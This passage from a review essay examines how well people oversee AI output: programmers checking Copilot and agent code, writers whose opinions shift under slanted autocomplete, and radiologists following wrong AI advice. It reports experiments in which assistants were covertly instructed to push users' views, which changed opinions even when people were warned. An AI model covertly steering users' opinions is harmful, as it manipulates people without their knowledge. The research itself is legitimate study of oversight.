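The programmers who misdescribed their own access rules had worked with an agent, which produces a lot of finished code at once. A copilot that completes one line at a time gives its user many more chances to check the code, so this section starts with evidence on how well programmers understand code from such copilots, then turns to tools that write more at a time.

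### One line at a time

In 2022, GitHub Copilot suggested the rest of a line or a short block of code in grey text, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, including Horvitz (2022), recorded 21 programmers using it and had them label each stretch of the recording with what they had been doing. The programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, and 14% writing new functionality. We can't infer from these figures how long people spend checking code now, because that version of the tool is old and the sessions lasted only about 12 minutes. But they do show that a copilot takes over some of the programmer's work and adds the work of evaluating its suggestions.

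The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, meaning to return to it later. They labelled 61 such stretches, and went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They weren't always being careless, because a suggestion can be too small to judge as well as too large. Copilot often offered a block one line at a time, and nobody can properly judge a line that calls a function that doesn't exist yet.

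How people checked the code also depended on whether they already knew what they wanted. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people program with Copilot and found two ways of working. In "acceleration", programmers know what to write next and use Copilot to write it faster. In "exploration", they don't know how to proceed and use Copilot to find an approach.

During acceleration, programmers checked a suggestion by comparing it with what they already had in mind. They looked for a function name or structure they expected, and one participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. This is a quick but real check, because the programmer's standard didn't come from the AI.

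During exploration, they had no such picture. They read more carefully, often line by line, and looked things up in the documentation. But some of their checks were weaker than they seemed. One participant, who didn't know a networking library, saw the same command in several of Copilot's suggestions and felt confident it was right. All the suggestions came from one model, so the repetition showed only that the model was consistent. The same participant said afterwards that they could use the library effectively but didn't understand it any better. Another participant never finished the task. Copilot's code had opened a file as read-only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file, and the participant spent a long time adding unrelated code.

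### From copilot to agent

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared a copilot with an agent in *Code with Me or for Me?*. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. Each student worked on the same type of task for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. The tasks were fairly realistic, such as fixing a bug in a large public code library or collecting and analysing web data.

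The students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. This is an increase of 35 percentage points, not 35% as the paper states, so the success rate more than doubled. Students who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

The evidence that the agent saved time is weaker than the evidence that it led to more correct work. The time comparison counts only correct solutions, about five with Copilot and 12 with the agent. It also excludes the time when the agent was working and the student was free to do something else. With that time included, the agent took 27.9 minutes.

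Of the 20 students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't test what the students had actually understood. The recordings suggest why understanding might be weaker with the agent. Students always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to ask the agent to run it and then explain what it had changed, so much of their evidence about the agent's work came from the agent. One student had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another thought Copilot's errors had been useful, because working through them made the changes easier to understand.

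### What students knew about their own code

*(Im)Paired Programming*, the 2026 experiment that linked automatic acceptance with weaker understanding, measured what Chen and colleagues had only asked about. Nishant Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses played on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

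Half the students had an agent that edited their files and showed them the changes. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt those snippets. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students had up to 50 minutes, and nobody told them they would have to answer questions about the code afterwards.

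The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions that a language model had generated from that student's code. While answering, they could see only the code snippets included in the questions.

| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and labels appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
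| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged across the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group 84%. Cohen's d, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was above 0.80, which is conventionally considered large. The gap was widest on questions about the JavaScript file, which held the rules of the game. The agent group answered 64% of those questions correctly, and the chatbot group 95%.

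These gaps don't all matter equally for control. The biggest one came from asking students to recognise their own code beside a version that did the same thing. That is largely a test of memory, and someone could fail it but still know exactly how the program behaves. The gap in knowing what a function is for is more worrying, because people who don't know that are badly placed to decide whether to keep the function. The two groups scored about the same on the questions about what a change would do, which come closest to testing whether someone understands the consequences of a decision. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

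The experiment also changed two things at once, because the agent worked in bigger pieces and did the typing. It shows that students understood their code better when they had to write or adapt it themselves, but it didn't test whether they would have understood the agent's code better if it had come in smaller pieces.

In the last part of the experiment, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own page: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the limited chatbot. The agent group scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). But its members had started from more complete pages, and when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first page, the agent group did worse. In a simplified model of the same data, better starting code raised the agent group's score by about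 18 points, and weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20.

The uncontrolled result is the better guide to whether people who used an agent can carry on without it, because better starting code is a real benefit of the agent. In that result, they did about as well as everyone else. The controlled result suggests a possible reason why their better starting code didn't help them more, but it can't prove that reason because, like the puzzle study, it adjusts for things measured after random assignment.

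In the chatbot group, students who had done better on a web programming quiz before the task built better first pages. In the agent group, students who had done better on the quiz understood their code better but didn't build better first pages, so a teacher would have had little idea from the pages alone which students understood their code.

Within the agent group, comprehension varied with how students reviewed the agent's changes. The six students who at some point let changes through automatically by sending the next prompt had an average comprehension score of 0.615. The 20 who clicked a button to accept all the changes together averaged 0.664, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777, which was still below the chatbot group's average.

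Students chose their own review habits, and some appear in more than one category. Those who reviewed file by file had also done better on the earlier quiz (0.714 against 0.603 for those who accepted code automatically). The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for quiz scores, but the groups are very small, and knowing the code well may lead people to review it more carefully. A fair test would assign people to different ways of reviewing.

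Students in the agent group knew that they understood less, and students' ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their scores. Both groups still preferred the agent to the chatbot. On average, the chatbot group rated using an agent for new tasks 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for using the chatbot and 4.1 for the option to switch between the two. One member of the agent group rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues leaned towards keeping Copilot over the agent, but Copilot was a familiar tool that also wrote code for them.

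GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the game is a small program. A current agent would make fewer mistakes and might explain its work better, but it can also write far more code from one prompt, so the gap in understanding could be smaller or larger today. The experiment measured only whether students knew their own code, not whether they learned anything they could use elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin tested the latter with programmers learning a new library.

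### Catching a fault

Programmers can understand every line of a program and still miss a fault, perhaps because they never considered what happens when a list is empty. They can also find a fault by running a program they haven't read. Researchers therefore can't use comprehension scores to measure how many errors people catch, and have to give people faulty code to check.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a small task to an AI, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and the AI wrote the code. If the code was correct, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small fault, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. Some of the AI's code was already faulty, often because the student had described the task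 wrongly.

Students who responded to a planted fault in their first piece of code by editing it got the program working 92% of the time before asking the AI again, compared with 63% for faults that arose naturally. The study's main figures, 90% and 51%, also count students who wrote a new prompt. Counting them favours the planted-fault group, because the AI had already solved the task once for those students and would usually do so again. The researchers also warn against treating the gap as a difference in difficulty, since students saw a planted fault only if their prompt had been good enough to produce correct code.

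The experiment shows that beginners can usually repair a small fault once they know it exists. The typical repair of a planted fault changed only four characters. The experiment does not show whether the students would have noticed the faults unprompted, because their instructions warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and they could see from failed tests when something was wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee coding agents, separates the two situations. Participants have an agent write short Python functions, some of which are wrong. A "blatant" defect makes the visible checks fail. A "silent" defect passes them, so participants can find it only by inspecting the code carefully, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The Auckland faults were all blatant in this sense. The exposed PDF files in the experiment by Kasibatla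 and colleagues were closer to a silent defect, because the programmer hadn't noticed them.

An experiment with 86 Python programmers comes closer to measuring how well people judge code when no failed test points to a problem. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked them to assess AI-written assertions of varying quality. An assertion is a line that states something that should be true at that point in the program, such as that a bank balance isn't negative. The programmers were poor at judging whether the assertions were correct and complete, and were too confident in their judgements.

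Ordinary functions may be easier to judge than assertions. But people use assertions to check other code, so a wrong one that looks right could give false reassurance. The overconfidence doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that students knew they understood less when they used an agent, since someone may admit to understanding a program poorly overall and still be too sure about a particular line.

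Surveys suggest that many people don't read AI-written code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Only 27% used unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code.

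All but one of the respondents had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most experienced programmers have also written code with subtle bugs themselves, and the survey does not compare the two. Respondents who accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (a correlation of 0.66). This is more telling, though it could partly reflect how much AI code each person used.

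Baumann and colleagues collected coding sessions from real projects, and agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of them. They used an automated scanner to check the commits for security weaknesses. Commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. Whoever committed this code either missed the weaknesses or let them through. But some of the scanner's warnings may be false alarms, and developers may leave everything to an agent mainly on projects where they care little about security.

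Other evidence is less worrying. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers who submitted AI-written changes didn't make disproportionately many bug fixes afterwards. Experienced developers may also check more carefully than students do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research suggesting that these developers consider an agent's first version unreliable and keep steering and editing it.

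### Explanations beside the code

If people find generated code hard to understand, an assistant could explain it as it appears. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that adds short labels to Copilot's suggestions. For example, two numbers in a command that draws a chart might be labelled "width and height of entire figure". For longer suggestions, the tool describes each block in the margin and explains a single line when the programmer points at it. The labels disappear once the programmer accepts the code or clicks elsewhere.

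The researchers tested Ivie on 32 programmers, nearly all of them graduate students. Each did two five-minute image-editing tasks with a library that most of them barely knew, using Ivie for one task and a chatbot that could explain any code they selected for the other. They then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the unfamiliar command in each task. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chatbot. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so many of them had learned little about the command with the chatbot. They also found Ivie less distracting and less demanding than the chatbot.

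The likely reason is that Ivie's labels were short and appeared without anyone having to ask. The chatbot gave much the same information, but in longer answers in a separate panel. The test may have favored Ivie, because the questions used brief descriptions much like its labels. The tasks also involved single commands in short programs, so the gain may not apply to the hundreds of lines an agent can write.

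Ivie's labels may have improved understanding without making people check more. The researchers expected programmers to study the code more closely with Ivie. Eye-tracking showed they looked at it for slightly less time, 3.4 minutes compared with 4.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A few programmers said the labels made them examine suggestions more carefully. The experiment didn't test whether anyone caught more errors.

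There is some reason to doubt that explanations would help programmers check code. Kaufman and Murali gave some of their programmers plain-language explanations of the assertions, but these brought no overall benefit. Explanations can also be wrong. Yan and colleagues checked 100 labels and judged 97 correct, but their check covered only two commands. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covered 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI explanations of code were often inaccurate or unclear. Newer models probably do better, but a mistaken explanation may be worse than no explanation. Earlier research cited in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that even incorrect explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations.

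Even a correct label describes only what the code does, so the programmer still has to compare that with what they need. A label reading "saves bookings in this browser" would have been short and accurate, but the tennis club's secretary might still have missed the problem.

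## Are people still the authors of what they write with AI?

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but writers rarely have such a test for prose. Only the writer can judge whether an essay says what they think, and an assistant's suggestions may influence that judgement as they write.

A person can be a text's author in three senses: they produced its words, they feel that it is theirs, or it expresses their views. Often a person is the author in one sense but not another. A politician may believe everything in a speech that an aide wrote, and a student may type every word of an essay whose argument came from a chatbot.

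Researchers measure each sense of authorship differently. Logs of keystrokes and accepted suggestions show who produced the words. Questionnaires measure psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. An assistant's effect on a writer's views is harder to measure, because nobody knows what that writer would have written alone. Researchers therefore compare people who wrote with an assistant to similar people who wrote without one. This can reveal an average shift in opinion but not which writers shifted.

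### Sentences or paragraphs

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how the size of a suggestion affects authorship. The researchers recruited 131 people through the health system of a large American university, and each person wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words. Participants wrote one essay without help, one with a key they could press to see up to five possible next sentences, and one with a key that showed up to five possible next paragraphs. They could edit whatever they accepted. Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 7, and the writers rated their own satisfaction and ownership on 20-point scales.

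| Compared with writing alone | Next-sentence suggestions | Next-paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | no significant change | about a fifth faster |
| Ownership (1–20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Satisfaction (1–20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |

Quality fell with single-sentence suggestions and rose with paragraph-long ones, a pattern the researchers call a U-shape. They suspect that sentence suggestions interrupt the writer's thinking, because the writer keeps stopping to judge fragments that aren't part of a larger plan. A suggested paragraph has some structure, which the writer can keep or adapt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and both changes in quality were small.

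The order of the tasks may also explain some of the pattern. The researchers used only three orders. In two of them, people moved straight from sentence suggestions to paragraph suggestions, and in none did they move straight from paragraphs to sentences. So 78 of the 131 writers had just practised with the tool when they reached the paragraph suggestions, and that practice may have improved those essays.

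People's sense of ownership fell as the AI's suggestions got longer. Those who wrote alone rated it at about 19.4 out of 20. Sentence suggestions lowered the rating by 3.7 points, and paragraph suggestions, which could be five times as long, lowered it by only two more. Shortening suggestions from paragraphs to sentences would therefore recover about a third of the loss, but in this experiment the essays were also worse with the shorter suggestions. The ownership question may have exaggerated the loss, since it began by telling people that they had collaborated with an AI.

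Satisfaction fell even when the essays improved. The researchers suggest that people value a text partly for the effort they put into it.

Paragraph suggestions raised quality scores by 0.53 for people who didn't write regularly, about a third of the group, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. Professional writers showed no significant change, but there were only about seven of them. Scores also rose by 0.55 for people who had never used writing software. Inexperienced writers may find it harder to tell whether a fluent paragraph says what they mean, so the people with the best reason to accept long suggestions could also be the least able to judge them.

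### What later studies add

The tool in that experiment ran on GPT-3, a 2020 model. A current model would write better sentences, which might remove the loss of quality. The loss of ownership seems more likely to persist. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people an editor that suggested one sentence at a time when asked. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote alone, although the work took less effort and its quality was broadly similar. Part of the difference could come from the kind of writing, because people wrote an email alone but a proposal and a cover letter with AI.

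Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen half of the writers, the assistant imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, but it also raised the share of suggested text in the finished text by about five percentage points. A company could therefore improve its ownership scores by having its assistant imitate users more closely, without giving them any more say in the content.

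What people use the AI for may matter more than the length of each suggestion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote without one did. Those who used the model only for information or advice gave about the same ratings as people who wrote without it. The heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, unlike the writers in the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues. In *NIRVANA* (2026), students who led the writing similarly felt more ownership than those who collaborated with the AI or had it generate the whole essay.

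But these comparisons grouped people by how they had used the AI, and people who care about authorship may be more likely to ask only for advice. A stronger test would randomly assign writers to get suggestions as they type, a complete draft, or comments on their own draft. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) compared no, limited and unlimited access to a language model, with only eight students in each group. Six of the eight with unlimited access still started the essay themselves, though they could have had the model do it. Students with more access took longer on average (30.4 minutes with unlimited access, 22.5 with none).

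### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

People often put their name to a text they don't feel is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. They wrote one themselves. For the other three, they changed up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one of three AI drafts, or were given one. Participants mostly said the AI postcards belonged to the AI. Yet when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI on any one of these postcards.

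Much of this silence may have come from the form, which had a blank box for the author. In a second experiment, 96 people received ready-made postcards and picked the authors from a list that included the AI, and 74% credited it. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that many people will disclose AI help if they have an easy way to do it.

The second experiment also casts doubt on ownership as a measure. Each person received one postcard supposedly written by an AI and another supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. AI had actually written both, and the participants had contributed almost nothing to either, yet they felt more ownership of the one they thought an AI had written. Their ratings must partly reflect what they thought of the helper, perhaps because a tool seems to have less claim to a text than a person does.

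Participants also credited Sasha more often than the AI, in 82% of cases. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic is larger than their counts could produce, so people may not be much more willing to credit a human than an AI.

### Remembering what one wrote

Someone who can't remember an essay will have trouble defending it. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, including Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents against Shneiderman in 1997. They divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while sensors recorded their brain activity. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with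 it.

According to Make Tech Easier's *MIT researchers wired EEG sensors onto 54 people writing essays*, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with about 11% of each of the other groups. Ness Labs' *Is ChatGPT really rotting our brains?* reports that none of the ChatGPT users quoted a sentence accurately. The ChatGPT users were also more likely to feel little or no ownership of their essays.

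The study attracted a lot of attention, mainly for its brain recordings. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into so small an experiment. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, and they point out that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session. They also criticise the quoting test. The original paper doesn't properly explain how the researchers matched quotations to essays, and reciting a sentence isn't the same as understanding an argument. Kosmyna's team asked people about their arguments but didn't report the results.

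The small sample is a serious problem for the brain data and the fourth session, but less so for the basic recall result. By these percentages, about 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote a sentence, compared with about two of the 18 people in each of the other groups. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The gap is harder to interpret, because people naturally remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, and someone who forgets the wording may still be able to explain and defend the argument. The unreported answers would have been better evidence of whether participants could do that.

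Stanković and colleagues make a similar point about ownership. People who used ChatGPT may have felt less like authors because they had written less. If so, their low sense of ownership was accurate, and strengthening that sense without changing who does the work would only make people less accurate about their contribution.

### Whose views the text expresses

A person can write most of a text, feel that it is theirs and still take some of its opinions from the assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Then 500 other people labelled the opinion in each sentence.

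People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's view of social media, whether that view was favourable or critical. Some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who spent the least time on their posts. But people who took four to six minutes to write the five required sentences also shifted toward the assistant's view. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant.

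The writers' own opinions seemed to shift as well. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation for each assistant, which is small. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced.

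The researchers hadn't recorded anyone's opinion before the task, so they could compare groups but not track how individuals' opinions changed. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with which Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers filled this gap in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions, but that comparison is less reliable because these people weren't a random group.

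One group in this experiment read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without its help. Their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with autocomplete, which suggests that something about writing alongside the suggestions also changed people's opinions. This matters for authorship because there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind after reading a good argument. If the arguments alone had caused the whole shift, writing with the assistant would have been much like reading a newspaper column.

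In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and those without one didn't. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it to others afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

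A general notice that an assistant may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect users. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the suggestions. The experiments didn't test that, or whether the new opinions lasted.

The experiments also don't establish the cause. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possibility, though its evidence isn't strictly causal. A suggestion that appears while someone is looking for an idea draws their attention to one way of framing the subject. When they rewrite the suggestion in their own tone and add their own experiences, they keep the framing. If this is right, rewriting AI text in one's own voice may make its point of view harder to notice.

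People still used some judgement of their own when writing with the assistants. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, they accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant disagreed with them, and they wrote most of their sentences themselves. Their views and the assistant's position both affected the text, though they were usually unaware of the assistant's influence.

### When nobody intends the slant

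The researchers in these experiments deliberately made their assistants one-sided. An ordinary assistant can also pull writers in one direction. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, a study of 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no instructions to favour any culture.

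The suggestions saved both groups about a third of their time, but they also made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI moved Indians' writing further towards the unaided American style (by 0.22 standard deviations) than it moved Americans' writing towards the unaided Indian style (0.12). These effects are small, and they are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

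The loss is clearer in the content of the essays. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An essay about biryani written without AI described the Malabar style and its nutmeg, while one written with AI praised "rich flavors and spices". The assistant's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the 36 essays that Indians wrote with AI.

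Most people still wrote about what they wanted. The assistant's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet Indians chose Christmas about as often with AI (13.9%) as without it (12.5%). AI had a larger effect on how they described their subjects. Even in the leave-email task, which didn't ask about culture, a program could tell Indian from American writers 83% of the time when they wrote without AI, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with it.

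Such a change is hard for the writer to catch because nothing in the text is false. Someone who accepts the suggestion "family gatherings" is still saying something true about Diwali, and may never notice that they would otherwise have written about something more specific.

### Editors and ghostwriters

One reply to these worries is that other people have always shaped the texts we sign. Ghostwriters write speeches and autobiographies, and editors cut and rearrange text, but the person whose name is on the work is still responsible for it. Some participants in the study by Draxler and colleagues made this comparison. One thought users didn't need to disclose AI help if they reviewed the text before sending it.

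The reply is right that people don't have to produce the words to count as authors. If a minister tells a speechwriter what to argue, cuts what she doesn't believe and can defend the rest, the speech expresses her views and she has made the decisions that matter most. The same is true of someone who gives an assistant a clear position to argue and revises the draft carefully.

But in medicine, ghostwriting and similar practices led journals to set rules that require more of an author than a signature. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require an author to have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version, and accepted responsibility for all of it. Someone who asks for an essay on a set topic and approves whatever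 arrives meets only the last two conditions, so they may be answerable for the essay without being its author.

A good ghostwriter also normally finds out what the client thinks before writing. Autocomplete may have only the topic and half a sentence to work from, but it still suggests a position, sometimes before the writer has one.

Human editors can slip in their own opinions too, and none of these experiments compared a biased assistant with a biased person, so the assistant may be no more persuasive. But an editor influences only the people they work with, while a popular model could push millions of people in the same direction. Even a small average shift could then matter. Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

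The medical journals' rules don't deal with this kind of influence. A participant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues could have planned the post, written most of it, approved it and accepted responsibility for it, and still have taken the opinion from the assistant. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

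## Do clinicians catch the machine's mistakes, and do explanations help?

Unlike a writer's opinion of standardised tests, a radiologist's diagnosis can be proved wrong, for example by a biopsy that finds a cancer the radiologist missed. Medical researchers can therefore give people advice known to be wrong and count how many accept it.

### Wrong advice about mammograms

Radiologists give each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps decide what happens to the patient next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

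| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

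The drop probably overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because part of it reflects help from the correct ones. The study can't separate the two effects. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, the correct suggestions added about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones took away about 40.

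The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI. The researchers chose them and presented them as the output of a new product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. At that error rate, the inexperienced group's results work out to about 62% correct overall. If one suggestion in 20 had been wrong and the group had responded to right and wrong suggestions as it did in the study, the figure would be about 77%.

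But radiologists might respond differently when errors are rarer. Someone who sees a mistake in every third or fourth case has good reason to become suspicious, while someone whose system errs once in 100 cases gets almost no practice at doubting it. So although the experiment exaggerates how often radiologists meet wrong advice, it may understate how readily they follow it.

Two other experiments support the finding that experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated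 Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference among trainee radiologists. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, but accuracy stayed about the same for trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation.

### Cancers that the software doesn't mark

Those two experiments mostly tested errors of commission. Experience seems to help less with errors of omission, when people miss what the software fails to flag.

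Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images with AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47 without it.

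The same readers handled the tool's false alarms better when they used AI. Of the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The tool had scored its own marks only 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

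The researchers advise the companies that make these tools to concentrate on missing fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. That advice would be sound if the pattern held up, but the order of the readings may explain it. Everyone read without AI first, and if they had become less inclined to call women back in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as they did. Two-thirds of the mammograms also showed cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds it in well under one woman in 100.

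Omissions are still likely to be harder to catch than false marks. A radiologist can look at a wrongly marked spot and see that it is normal tissue, but nothing directs them to an unmarked cancer. Adding marks to reduce omissions would slow readers down, because they took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

### Training doctors to doubt

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional sources and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly selected half of the doctors, the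 researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

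These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, the planted errors lowered the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 29 points in the other half. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

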